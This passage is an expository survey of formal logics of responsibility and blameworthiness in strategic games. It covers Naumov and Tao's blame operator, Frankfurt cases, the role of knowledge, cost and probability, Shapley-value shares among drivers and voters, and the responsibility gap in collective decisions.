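
- φ is true on every play in which *a* acts as it actually did.
- φ is false on at least one play of the game.

The negative condition requires that φ was not already settled before the agent chose. Shi (2023) explains in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* that without this condition, every agent would be responsible for the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. Each assassin meets both conditions, since the victim survives on the play where neither shoots.

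Gladyshev and colleagues call responsibility active when an agent's actions make an outcome unavoidable, and passive when the agent could have prevented the outcome. The two charges against the grandfather illustrate the difference. He was actively responsible for breaking the law because possessing a gun guaranteed that he broke it. He was passively responsible for his granddaughter's death because he could have prevented it, though nothing he did guaranteed it.

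An agent can be responsible for one event in two ways, by seeing to it and by having been able to prevent it. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light with a heavy lorry close behind him. The lorry could not have stopped in time, and it smashed into his car. In their model, the vehicles collide if and only if the uncle brakes. The uncle therefore both saw to the collision and could have prevented it by driving on, while the lorry driver did neither. But the uncle braked because he was trying to obey the law, and most people would ask why the lorry was following so closely. The model starts after the lorry driver chose to do so, and it covers only what each driver could do once the light had changed.

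Jiang and Naumov's clemency example shows active responsibility without passive responsibility. An innocent prisoner on death row will live only if both a clemency board and the state governor support his petition. Suppose first that they decide at the same time. If both refuse, each has guaranteed the execution, but neither could have prevented it, because support from one is not enough. If the board supports the petition and the governor refuses, the governor's support would have saved the prisoner. But he could not have guaranteed that when he chose, because the board might have refused.

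| Agent and play | Guaranteed the harm (S) | Could have guaranteed safety (B) | Made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grandfather exposes the gun, girl dies** | no | yes | yes |
| **Uncle brakes, lorry hits him** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Lorry driver in the same collision** | no | no | no |
| **Governor refuses, board refuses** | yes | no | no |
| **Governor refuses, board supports** | yes | no | yes |
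| **Ana or Ben, both swerve north** | no | no | yes |

An investigator who used only S would clear the grandfather of the death, and one who used only B would clear a governor who had made an innocent man's fate unavoidable.

In one-move games B is nevertheless expressible in terms of S. Shi reports a result that Naumov and Tao published in 2021, which in the present notation is:

B<sub>a</sub>φ ↔ φ ∧ S<sub>a</sub>¬S<sub>a</sub>¬φ

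For the grandfather, the right-hand side means that the girl died, and that by leaving the gun out he saw to it that he did not see to her survival. The outer S is true because he could have hidden the gun and so seen to her survival. Failing to prevent a harm is therefore equivalent to actively giving up a way to guarantee that it does not happen. Naumov and Tao also proved that no formula can define S using B alone.

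### Games with several moves

When agents act one after another, a strategy becomes a plan that can respond to earlier moves. If Ben can see which way Ana swerves before he has to choose, he can plan to take the other side. This plan guarantees that they won't collide even before Ana moves, so if they do collide, Ben could have prevented it. Ana still has no strategy that guarantees this. Jiang and Naumov point out that making simultaneous choices sequential never removes a strategy that guaranteed prevention, since an agent can ignore what it has seen and take the same action as before. But it can create new ones, as it does for Ben.

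Shi represents such games as trees. Each branching point, or node, belongs to the agent whose turn it is, and each endpoint is an outcome. An agent is counterfactually responsible for φ in an outcome if φ is true there and, at some node on the path to that outcome, the agent had a strategy that guaranteed φ would be false.

Montana's clemency procedure, as it stood in 2014, shows how an agent's ability to prevent a harm can depend on the order of moves. The board acted first, and the governor could free a prisoner only if the board had recommended it. Suppose the harm is that an innocent prisoner stays in prison. At the start, the governor cannot guarantee the prisoner's release, because the board may refuse. Once the board has recommended clemency, he can. If he then refuses, the harm was preventable by him, which it would not have been if he and the board had chosen simultaneously. If the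 governor had to act first, his approval would not guarantee release, and the board would gain the decisive power after he approved.

Shi's definition counts a strategy at any node on the path, however early, so the result also depends on where the tree begins. If braking came too late in Santa Monica, the car could not have prevented the harm in a tree that begins when the girl appears, but it might have been able to in one that begins when the car chooses its approach speed. Stating the node with the verdict resolves this, as in "preventable by the car from the moment it chose its approach speed".

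Extending "seeing to it" to several moves is harder, and Shi criticises both existing proposals. One of them, strategic seeing-to-it, depends on whether the agent's whole plan guaranteed φ. Suppose the board denies clemency and the governor had privately planned to refuse it anyway. His plan guaranteed that the prisoner would stay in prison, but he never acted on it and nobody else can observe it. Shi compares holding him responsible to punishing thoughtcrime.

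The other proposal, achievement seeing-to-it, picks out the agent whose move removed the last possibility that φ would be false. Shi objects with the case of a doctor who has a treatment that is certain to work, but leaves a dying patient unattended for six days before giving it on the seventh. The treatment removes the last possibility of death, but the patient could have died on any of the previous days, so it would be odd to praise the doctor for ensuring the recovery.

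Shi combines the two ideas. An agent is responsible for seeing to φ if it removed the last possibility that φ would be false and, at every node on the path, had a strategy that guaranteed φ. The doctor fails the second requirement, having given up the guarantee by leaving the patient to chance. The Montana board meets both requirements when it denies clemency, so it is responsible for seeing to it that the prisoner stays in prison, even though it could not have guaranteed his release.

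Shi also proves that, in games with several moves, neither form of responsibility can be defined in terms of the other. The formula that recovers B from S therefore works only in one-move games, and someone investigating conduct that unfolds over time has to apply both tests.

### Frankfurt's counterexamples

Jiang and Naumov present the principle of alternative possibilities as Frankfurt's definition of responsibility, but Frankfurt stated it to argue that it is false. In his best-known example, a man called Black wants another man, Jones, to do something, say, shoot somebody. Black would prefer not to get involved, so he waits to see what Jones will decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will manipulate his brain to make him shoot. Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting, yet he seems fully responsible.

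The example becomes a game if we give Black a choice between standing by, ready to intervene, and staying away.

| | Black stands by | Black stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Jones decides to shoot** | death | death |
| **Jones decides not to** | death, because Black forces him | no harm |

The actual play is in the top left-hand cell. Jones is not blamable for the death in the sense of B, because deciding not to shoot does not guarantee that the victim lives. He also did not make the difference, because the victim dies either way with Black standing by. But he did see to the death, because his decision guaranteed it and the bottom right-hand cell shows that it was not already settled. The same pattern occurs in the clemency game when the board and the governor both refuse.

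Deliberative STIT seems to give the verdict Frankfurt wants, but that verdict depends on treating Black as an agent who might have stayed away. If Black is instead a permanent feature of the situation, the right-hand column of the table disappears, the death is settled in advance, and Jones no longer sees to it. The table is also symmetrical, so Black sees to the death just as Jones does, merely by standing by.

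Actual causation separates the two men better. The example is a case of pre-emption, like the heart attack that killed Batman before the cannonball could. If we change Jones's decision while holding fixed that Black did not intervene, the victim lives, so Jones's decision caused the death. If Black stays away instead of standing by, Jones still shoots, so Black did not cause it. Kerkhove and colleagues show that where a cause depends on holding some facts fixed, the agent has a strategy to avoid the outcome in an altered game in which those facts cannot change, again assuming that the other agents follow the causal model. Jones, for example, could have prevented the death in a game where Black never intervenes. They acknowledge that the method requires knowing in advance which facts to hold fixed.

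Defenders of the principle reply that Frankfurt has described the outcome too coarsely. Jones could not prevent the death, but perhaps he could prevent it from happening because of *his own decision*. Let *k* mean "the victim dies because Jones decided to shoot". Since *k* is false on every play where Jones decides not to shoot, B<sub>Jones</sub>*k* is true although B<sub>Jones</sub>(death) is false. The language of B can express this because its sentences describe plays, not only outcomes. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls such a remaining alternative a "flicker of freedom" and doubts that it is substantial enough to support responsibility. His doubt is strongest if Black reacts to an involuntary sign, such as a blush, before Jones has decided. Blushing is not an action, so it cannot be part of a strategy, and B<sub>Jones</sub>*k* may then be false as well.

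Another reply, associated with Robert Kane and David Widerker, concerns the sign that Black relies on. If the blush, or its absence, determines what Jones will decide, he has only one option left by the time he decides, and anyone who thinks determinism excludes responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If it does not, Jones can still change his mind after Black has concluded that he need not intervene. The game then has a later node at which Jones can guarantee that he does not shoot, so he could have prevented the death. Frankfurt's supporters have responded with examples that involve no prior sign, and philosophers still disagree about whether these work.

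The dispute affects the word "blamable" more than the test behind it. In the version of the story where Black cannot fail, Jones could not have prevented the death, and Frankfurt would agree. But Frankfurt denies that this excuses Jones. If Frankfurt is right, a negative result from B does not clear Jones of blame, and an investigator still has to ask whether Jones caused the death.

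## Adding knowledge, cost and probability to the test

A positive result from B doesn't settle blame either. An agent may have had a safe action without knowing which one it was, or may have known but faced a severe loss for taking it. B also gives a negative result whenever even the best available action leaves a tiny chance of harm, as it does for almost everyone who practises medicine or drives on ice. Logicians have amended the test for each of these cases, and each amendment needs information that the original test doesn't.

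### Knowing which action is safe

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, describe a self-driving truck whose brakes fail as it approaches a junction where it should give way to a car. The truck turns on its flashing lights and broadcasts a distress signal to other self-driving vehicles. The car's human driver sees the lights but cannot receive the signal. She can avoid a collision by either slowing down or speeding up, depending on the truck's exact speed, which she doesn't know.

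| | Truck's speed is low | Truck's speed is high |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slows down** | collision | no harm |
| **Car speeds up** | no harm | collision |

The truck is in fact slow, she slows down, and they collide. The table has the same pattern as Ana and Ben's, except that its columns are facts about the world instead of another driver's choices. If we describe the game with the truck's actual speed, speeding up would have guaranteed safety. B then implies that she could have prevented the collision, although all she did was guess wrong. Naumov and Tao think a court would be unlikely to hold her responsible.

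The amended game has a set of initial states and, for each agent, a relation linking the states that the agent cannot tell apart. A play now consists of an initial state, everyone's actions and an outcome. For B<sub>C</sub>φ to be true, φ must still have happened, but C must now have had a single joint action that would have prevented φ from *every* initial state that C cannot distinguish from the actual one.

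The driver knows that there is a safe action for each of the truck's two possible speeds, but no single action is safe at both, so she is not blamable. The miners' puzzle, a problem for standard deontic logic, involves the same kind of ignorance. A self-driving car in her place would learn the truck's speed from the signal. If it slowed down anyway, it would be blamable, even though she was not blamable for the same manoeuvre.

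Not knowing about a danger is therefore no excuse if some action is safe whether or not the danger exists. Before the girl in Santa Monica emerged, the Waymo car could not detect whether a child was behind the SUV. If approaching at 10 mph would have been safe either way, that action met the amended condition. Whether 10 mph was slow enough depends on sight lines and braking distances.

For a coalition, two states count as indistinguishable only if no member can tell them apart, so the definition pools what the members know. Suppose the driver has a passenger who hears the truck's speed on a radio and says nothing. The passenger knows what to do but has no control over the car, and the driver has control but doesn't know. Neither is blamable alone, but as a coalition they are. Gladyshev and colleagues consider pooled knowledge too weak a basis for blame. They require every member of the group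 to know that the joint action would work, and on that condition the pair is not responsible, because the driver did not know. (Whether the passenger had a duty to warn her is a separate question.)

The axioms change accordingly. Under the original Fairness axiom, a coalition that is to blame for a harm on one play is to blame on every play where that harm occurs. The new version extends blame only to those that start from states the coalition cannot distinguish from the actual one. Blame for Cause now applies only if the coalition knows that φ never happens without ψ. Naumov and Tao prove that the amended system is sound and complete.

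This refinement is needed whenever the right action depended on something the agent may not have known. It requires evidence of which situations the agent could tell apart at the time. An investigator can get some of this evidence from a machine's stored sensor data and messages, but for a person has to rely largely on testimony and on what was visible.

### Ignorance that the agent could have cured

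The amended test is too lenient towards agents who could easily have learned what they didn't know. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine a doctor who honestly believes that a drug has no harmful side effects and gives it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. The doctor had received literature warning of this danger but was too lazy to read it. Suppose also that the patient would have needed this drug to survive if it was safe, and a different treatment if it wasn't. Then no prescription was safe in both of the states the doctor couldn't tell apart, so the amended test clears him.

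Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge him by the beliefs he would have had if he had read the warning. In Naumov and Tao's framework, this means replacing the states he could not distinguish with those he still could not have distinguished after reading it.

Another solution is to start the game earlier, when he could still have read the literature. He could then have followed a plan of reading it first and prescribing accordingly, which works whether or not the drug is dangerous. The logic of Gladyshev and colleagues can express this with a formula for the claim that, two steps ago, the agent knew of a first action after which it would know of a second action that prevents the harm. Here, the first action is reading and the second is prescribing the right treatment.

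But plans of this kind are too easy to find. The doctor could also have telephoned the manufacturer about every prescription, and the driver at the junction could have fitted a radio receiver to her car. Neither definition specifies which enquiries it is reasonable to expect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explicitly leave the choice of beliefs to whoever applies their definition. They would not, for example, accept a drunk driver's own estimate of his chance of hitting someone. Whether ignorance excuses an agent therefore depends on a standard of enquiry from outside the logic, such as a professional code.

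### Prevention at a limited cost

In October 2011, a van ran over a two-year-old girl in the Chinese city of Foshan. Eighteen people passed her before a stranger moved her to the side of the road and told her mother. The girl later died in hospital. Many people in China blamed the passers-by, but others pointed to the risks of helping. Earlier, in Nanjing, a young man had taken an old woman to hospital after she fell, and a court ordered him to pay 40% of her medical costs. The court reasoned that he would have left sooner if he had not caused the fall.

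*The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) uses the Foshan case to add cost to the test. Every action in its games has a cost of zero or more, at least one action has zero cost, and the cost of a joint action is the sum of its members' costs. The formula B<sub>C</sub><sup>s</sup>φ means the same as B<sub>C</sub>φ in the original test, except that the joint action that would have prevented φ must cost at most *s*.

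The paper's simplified version of the case has three passers-by. Helping costs ¥1,000 towards the medical bill and ignoring the girl costs nothing. Help from either of the first two would save her life, but the third arrives too late. All three ignore her and she dies. For each of the first two, the formula is false at *s* = 999 and true at *s* = 1,000. For the third, it is false at every *s*, because he could not have saved her however much he spent.

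Raising *s* can turn a negative verdict into a positive one but never the reverse. The lowest *s* that gives a positive verdict is therefore the price of prevention, which is ¥1,000 for the first passer-by. Cao and Naumov call *s* the degree of blameworthiness. The name is confusing because they adopt the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that people deserve less blame the more they would have had to sacrifice.

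Because of the free action, a coalition's price does not rise when it gains members who have nothing to contribute. If the third passer-by joins the first, he can do nothing, and the two can still save the girl for ¥1,000. If two coalitions have no members in common, and one could have prevented φ for *s* and the other ψ for *t*, together they could have prevented both for *s* + *t*. Apart from the costs, the axioms are the same as in the original logic of blame, and Cao and Naumov prove that this system is also complete.

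Their definition uses the total cost of prevention, which they call the absolute sacrifice, and ignores what the agent spent. They call the difference between the two amounts the relative sacrifice. Suppose a manufacturer can leave out a brake at no cost, fit a weak one for ¥1,000 or fit a sound one for ¥1,010. It fits the weak brake, and an accident follows that only the sound one would have prevented. If the limit is ¥100, the absolute measure implies that the accident was too expensive to prevent, while the relative measure counts only the extra ¥10, which is within the limit. Cao and Naumov agree that the relative measure suits cases where someone has cut corners on safety.

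They defend the absolute measure with another version of the Foshan case, in which the first passer-by is on his way to spend ¥1,000 on a wheelchair for his ill child. If he pays for the girl's care instead, his relative sacrifice is zero, which is clearly wrong. The absolute measure is right here, but only by accident, because it would give the same figure if he had been on his way to buy a watch. Both measures count money spent, whereas the case for excusing him depends on what his child would go without.

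An investigator needs this refinement when prevention was possible but would have required a real sacrifice. It requires a cost for each action on a common scale and a limit *s*, which the logic doesn't supply. The costs must be certain, but the people who defended the passers-by were worried about a bill of unknown size. The model also assumes that prompt help guaranteed survival. If there had been even a 1% chance of the girl dying despite prompt help, the formula would be false for all three passers-by at every *s*.

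### Degrees of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner drop the guarantee and ask how much the agent's choice raised the probability of the harm. They start from a causal model like the one used to define harm, but with a probability for each way the world might be before the agent acts. Let *a* be the action taken, *a′* an alternative and φ the harm. The first quantity is the increase in risk:

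δ(*a*, *a′*, φ) = max{0, P(φ if *a*) − P(φ if *a′*)}

The second is a discount for cost. Let *c*(*a*) be the expected cost of an action in units of utility, including effort and danger, and let *N* be a number larger than the cost of any available action. The degree of blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a′* is then

db<sub>N</sub>(*a*, *a′*, φ) = δ(*a*, *a′*, φ) · (*N* − max{*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0}) / *N*

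and the degree of blameworthiness of *a* for φ is the highest value that any alternative gives. If the alternative costs no more than the action taken, the fraction is 1 and there is no discount. A very large *N* makes cost almost irrelevant. (The paper's commentary on this definition prints the fraction once with its signs reversed. That version could never fall below 1, so the definition itself is the one to use.)

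For example, a hospital discharges a patient who has a 0.30 chance of a serious relapse at home. Keeping her for another week would have reduced the chance to 0.05 at a cost of 20 units. Sending a nurse to visit her at home would have reduced it to 0.15 at a cost of 5. Discharging her costs nothing. With *N* = 100, the degree relative to another week in hospital is 0.25 × 80/100 = 0.20. The other values follow in the same way:

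| *N* | Compared with another week | Compared with nurse visits | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 0.245 | 0.149 | 0.245 |
| **100** | 0.20 | 0.143 | 0.20 |
| **25** | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Lowering *N* reduces the degree and also changes which alternative determines it. At *N* = 100, the main complaint against the hospital is that it did not keep the patient, but at *N* = 25 it is that no nurse visited her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective and expect *N* to vary with the situation. Investigators should therefore report the *N* they used along with the degree.

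The degree is also the same whether or not the patient relapses, because it depends only on probabilities before the act. It measures how badly the hospital chose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require causation as well as blameworthiness for moral responsibility, so the hospital is morally responsible for a relapse only if the discharge also caused it.

The degree can be high even where B is false, because it depends on the probabilities of the other agents' actions. If Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to swerve north or south, both of her options carry a 0.5 chance of collision, and her degree is 0. If she has good reason to think he will go north with probability 0.9, her going north carries a 0.9 chance of collision and her going south a 0.1 chance. Since both options cost the same, her degree for going north is 0.8, although she had no way to guarantee a miss.

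An alternative counts only if it reduces the risk of the harm in question. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who can pull a lever when six people are about to die. Pulling it does nothing for five of them but cuts the sixth person's chance of death to 0.2. Someone who leaves the lever alone has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it has no cost, 0.8 for the sixth. Awkwardly, a person who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for the one death, because the formula considers one outcome at a time and leaves out the five lives saved. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle such cases with a separate definition of intention, under which the person intended to save the five but not to kill the one.

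The test must allow for degrees when no option was entirely safe. Calculating them requires the probability of harm under every option, including those the agent did not take. Accident records do not give these probabilities directly, because people who chose the safer option may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

### Responsibility for taking a risk

Gladyshev and colleagues also reject the guarantee, but they keep a yes-or-no verdict. They treat a high risk as a bad outcome whether or not the harm follows. Laws against reckless driving and against leaving guns within a child's reach do the same. If the grandfather in Muscoy exposes the gun and the girl lives, the test can still be applied to her death, because the verdict concerns how probable her death was.

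In one example, a medical system chooses a treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying if untreated. Treatments A, B and C reduce this to 55%, 30% and 10%. In another, a self-driving car on a highway has a 0.001% risk of an accident if it keeps its speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and none if it stops in a parking lot. Under the ordinary test for preventability, the medical system is never responsible, even if it chooses A and the patient dies. But the car is responsible for any accident, including one at a steady speed, because it could have parked.

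The models are trees of states, and each state after an action records how likely each result of that action was. A patient who survives treatment A is therefore in a state where the probability of death is still on record as 55%. The language combines four operators:

- Pr(φ) ≥ α means that the probability of φ is at least α.
- [δ<sub>G</sub>]φ means that φ is true after group G performs the joint action δ<sub>G</sub>, whatever the others do.
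- Yφ means that φ was true one step earlier (Y stands for "yesterday").
- K<sub>i</sub>φ means that agent *i* knows φ. E<sub>G</sub>φ abbreviates "everyone in G knows φ".

The paper uses these operators to define three kinds of responsibility. Each definition also requires that no smaller part of the group could have done the same, a clause left out here.

1. Exceeding a threshold α: Pr(φ) > α ∧ Y∃δ<sub>G</sub>E<sub>G</sub>[δ<sub>G</sub>]Pr(φ) ≤ α. The risk is above α, and the group knew of an action that would have kept it at or below α.
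2. Failing to minimise the risk: ∃*r*(Pr(φ) ≥ *r* ∧ Y∃δ<sub>G</sub>E<sub>G</sub>[δ<sub>G</sub>]Pr(φ) < *r*). The group knew of an action that would have made the risk lower than it is.
3. Increasing the risk: ∃*r*(Pr(φ) > *r* ∧ Y(Pr(φ) = *r* ∧ ∃δ<sub>G</sub>E<sub>G</sub>[δ<sub>G</sub>]Pr(φ) ≤ *r*)). The risk is higher than before the action, and the group knew how to avoid raising it.

With a threshold of 20% for the treatments and 0.001% for the car, the verdicts are:

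| Action | Risk | Exceeded threshold | Failed to minimise | Increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment A** | 55% | yes | yes | no |
| **Treatment B** | 30% | yes | yes | no |
| **Treatment C** | 10% | no | no | no |
| **Car keeps its speed** | 0.001% | no | yes | no |
| **Car speeds up** | 0.005% | yes | yes | yes |
| **Car stops** | 0 | no | no | no |

None of the definitions works in every case. Minimising risk suits the choice of treatment, but by that standard the car is at fault for driving at all. The third definition suits the car, but under it a system does nothing wrong by prescribing A when C was available, because 55% is still better than no treatment. The risk before the action is also a baseline that someone has to choose, like the default in the definitions of harm.

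A less obvious fault of a threshold is that making it stricter can free the worst choice from blame. If we lower it to 5% for the treatments, even choosing A is blameless, because no treatment brings the risk down to 5%. Gladyshev and colleagues object instead that laws against endangerment rarely state a probability. They also suggest a version of the second definition that allows slightly more risk than the safest option. An allowance of 0.001 percentage points would clear the car that keeps its speed but not the one that speeds up. They present the logic itself as their main contribution, since it can express all of these definitions and others.

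The proof system has axioms for actions, probability, the previous step and knowledge. Gladyshev and colleagues prove it complete by building, for any formula that cannot be derived, a finite model in which that formula is false. The formula determines a limit on the model's size, so a computer can in principle determine whether a formula is true in some model. Checking a formula in a given model is much easier and takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. The model and the formula can still be large when there are many agents, because the model covers every combination of their actions and "there is a joint action" abbreviates a list with one entry for each combination.

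To obtain these results, Gladyshev and colleagues allow only a finite set of probability values, which the modeller fixes in advance. The second and third definitions compare the probability of the same harm at different moments, which most logics of probability cannot do. With finitely many values, "there is an *r*" can be written as a long "or" over the list. They point out that people often state risks in such categories anyway, as medicine leaflets do with "fewer than 1 in 1,000". But if the categories are broad, an agent can raise a risk within one of them and the logic will not represent the increase. The definitions also cover only a fixed number of past steps, so they cannot express that the agent had a safer option at some unspecified earlier time.

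### Dividing a risk between two drivers

Gladyshev and colleagues' verdicts do not show how much each of several agents contributed to a risk. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate this for two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If both cars brake, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops. Even if both brake, the chance of a crash is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so no agent or coalition could have guaranteed safety and B is false for all of them.

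Suppose neither car brakes. For each group of cars, we calculate the lowest probability of a crash that the *other* cars could have achieved while the group kept to what it did:

- Both cars keep to not braking: 1
- Only the first does, and the second brakes: 0.6
- Only the second does, and the first brakes: 0.2
- Neither is held to what it did, and both brake: 0.12

Mu and Najib then use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. We add the cars to the group one at a time, note how much each raises the probability, and average over every order in which they could join. The first car raises it from 0.12 to 0.6 if it joins first, and from 0.2 to 1 if it joins second. Its degree of responsibility is therefore ½(0.48) + ½(0.8) = 0.64. The second car's degree is ½(0.08) + ½(0.4) = 0.24. The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop.

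The two shares add up to 0.88, which is the probability of a crash minus the 0.12 that nobody could have removed. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up this way, that agents with identical contributions get equal shares, and that an agent who makes no difference to any group gets a share of 0. If both cars brake and crash anyway, each has a degree of 0.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ is 0.8 for the first car if it is certain that the second won't brake, and 0.4 for the second if it is certain that the first won't. Each figure is the amount by which that car's failure to brake raises the probability of a crash when the other car also fails to brake. The two figures add up to more than the probability of the crash. The Shapley value averages each figure with the increase that car would have caused if the other had braked.

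Changing what a car can do changes its share of the responsibility, even if its behaviour stays the same. If the second car's brakes were certain to work, its share would rise to 0.6 and the first car's would fall to 0.4. B would then be true only of the second car, because it could have guaranteed safety. The first car would still have a substantial share of the responsibility, even though it could not have ruled out the crash.

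Mu and Najib also give a yes-or-no definition of responsibility, which does not always match the degree. An agent is responsible if it belongs to a group whose strategies together guarantee the harm, and the other members' strategies alone would not. Both cars meet this condition when neither brakes. If the first car doesn't brake and the second brakes but skids into it, no group's strategies guarantee the crash. Neither car is then responsible by this definition, although the first car's degree is 0.48. The degree is more useful than the yes-or-no definition when almost nothing is certain.

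The paper includes a logic for stating such degrees of responsibility, and proves that checking its formulas needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time needed may still grow exponentially. It also lets agents subtract a multiple of their degree of responsibility from their reward. For harms defined as reaching or leaving certain states, finding strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone also needs only polynomial memory. These results are mathematical, without experiments, and Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility.

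Their method suits harms to which several agents contributed and which none of them could have ruled out. It requires the probability of each result and every agent's *strategy*, which is the probability that the agent would take each action in each state. The developer of a self-driving car may be able to recover the car's strategy from its software. For a human driver, a crash report records only the action taken, so an investigator would have to estimate the rest from how similar drivers behave.

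## Harm that depends on several agents

Sometimes no one person can prevent a harm, but a few people together easily could. Voting is a simple example. Kim, Lee and Max sit on the safety committee of a chemical plant and vote by secret ballot on whether to install a new valve. All three know that the valve is defective. If at least two vote yes, the plant installs the valve, which bursts and injures a worker.

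None of Kim, Lee and Max can guarantee the worker's safety alone, because the other two may both vote yes. Any two of them can guarantee it by both voting no, since that leaves at most one yes vote. Under the operator B, therefore, every pair is blamable whenever the injury happens, but no single voter ever is.

Suppose Kim and Lee vote yes and Max votes no. Kim and Lee are blamable as a pair, as one would expect. Kim and Max are also blamable as a pair, although Max voted no, because they had a joint action that would have prevented the injury. B does not depend on whether Max carried out his half of that action.

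### Blaming a group that includes a dissenter

Naumov and Tao defend their broad use of "blame" by appealing to ordinary English, in which a headline that blames millennials for the decline of American cheese does not imply that no millennial likes cheese. Cao and Naumov use similar headlines but concede that one may question whether a larger coalition should be blamed for what part of it did. The defence is sound if B means only that the group had the power to prevent the harm. In that case, blaming Kim and Max as a pair does not imply that Max did anything wrong.

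The minimality condition requires that no smaller part of the group could have prevented the harm. It excludes the group of all three voters, because two are enough to prevent it. It does not exclude the pair of Max and Kim, because neither could have guaranteed safety alone, so Max still belongs to a minimal group.

A restriction that helps Max has to consider what each member actually did. We can add a third condition to B, that no member of the coalition did its part in any of the coalition's joint actions that would have guaranteed safety. The only such action for Kim and Max was for both to vote no, and Max did vote no, so the pair is no longer blamable. The same is true of Lee and Max, so Kim and Lee are the only pair still blamable. The new condition changes nothing for a single agent, since an agent who had taken an action that guaranteed safety would have prevented the harm.

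This repair has two drawbacks. The Fairness axiom fails, because Kim and Max are blamable if they both vote yes and Lee votes no, but not if Max votes no and Lee votes yes. The condition also removes blame for failures to coordinate. Ana and Ben, the drivers who both swerved north, could have guaranteed a miss by swerving in opposite directions. Ana did her part in one such plan and Ben did his part in the other, so they are no longer blamable under the amended test, even as a pair.

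*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) starts from the members instead. It gives each group member's decision a "member contribution", measured as an increase in probability, and combines these contributions into a value for the group. A no vote does not make the injury more likely, so Max should contribute nothing on such a measure. Kim and Max as a pair may still receive a high value, depending on the rule for combining the contributions.

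### Dividing responsibility into shares

Baier and colleagues give a group the value 1 if it contains a responsible coalition and 0 otherwise. They then divide responsibility among individual agents with the Shapley value, the averaging rule that Mu and Najib apply to probabilities of harm. If agents join the group one at a time, an agent's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its joining raises the value from 0 to 1.

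The result depends on whether responsibility is *strategic*, meaning the coalition could have guaranteed safety given what its members knew, or *causal*, meaning it could have avoided the harm given how the others acted. Both kinds require the coalition to be minimal.

Kim and Lee vote yes, and Max votes no. Any two voters could have guaranteed safety, so on the strategic account the value rises to 1 when the second person arrives. Three people can arrive in six orders, and each person is second in two of them, so each has a share of 1/3. On the causal account, either Kim or Lee alone could have avoided the injury by switching to no, so the value rises to 1 when the first of them arrives. Kim comes before Lee in three of the six orders, so Kim and Lee each have a share of 1/2 and Max has none.

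| Votes (Kim, Lee, Max) | Account | Kim | Lee | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **yes, yes, no** | strategic | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **yes, yes, no** | causal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **yes, yes, yes** | strategic | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **yes, yes, yes** | causal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The strategic shares have the same defect as coalition blame, since Max's share is 1/3 however he votes. They describe how much power each voter had, so an investigator who wants to know who brought about the injury should use the causal shares. The two can differ sharply, as in another of Baier and colleagues' examples. Ten marksmen form a firing squad, and exactly one of them has a live bullet without knowing it. If he fires, each marksman's strategic share is 1/10, but the causal share is 1 for the marksman with the live bullet and 0 for everyone else.

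Kim's causal share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if Max also votes yes, although Kim has done nothing different. Baier and colleagues warn against such comparisons. A share ranks the agents within one play and is not meant for comparing plays, games or kinds of responsibility. The shares normally add up to 1, so they also shrink as the number of agents grows. If eleven people vote and a candidate loses by four votes to seven, each of the seven has a causal share of 1/7. (The paper prints 1/4, but seven such shares would add up to more than 1.)

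A group's responsibility may not always be divisible among its members. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which also uses the Shapley value, cites the philosopher David Cooper's 1968 argument that sometimes a collective is to blame but no particular member is. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. The group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1, because the fishermen could have agreed to fish less, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide it among them.

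### The responsibility gap

The responsibility gap is the set of outcomes for which no single agent is counterfactually responsible. In the secret ballot, the gap contains all four combinations of votes that lead to the injury. The committee could install a valve that all its members know is defective, and each member could truthfully say they had no way to guarantee a different result.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) identifies the decision procedures that have no gap. It represents a procedure as a tree in which the agents may act simultaneously at each node, and every path ends in Yes or No. An agent is a *dictator* at a node if the agent has one strategy from that node that guarantees Yes and another that guarantees No. The procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every complete path passes through a node with a dictator. Different paths may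 have different dictators.

When everyone knows all the earlier moves, a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. One direction is easy, since a dictator on the path could have secured the opposite result. The other is an argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose a procedure has no gap, but one of its paths has no dictator. Somebody is responsible at the end of that path, so at some node on it somebody could guarantee one of the two results. Take the first such node, and say that agent *a* could guarantee No there. Since *a* is not a dictator, *a* could not guarantee Yes.
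2. From that node, play can continue in such a way that *a* can always still guarantee No but never becomes able to guarantee Yes. It ends in No.
3. Somebody must be responsible for this No, and so must have been able to guarantee Yes at some node. From the chosen node onwards that was not *a*. Nor was it anyone else, because one agent cannot be able to guarantee Yes while another can guarantee No. It must have been at an earlier node, but the chosen node was the first at which anybody could guarantee anything.

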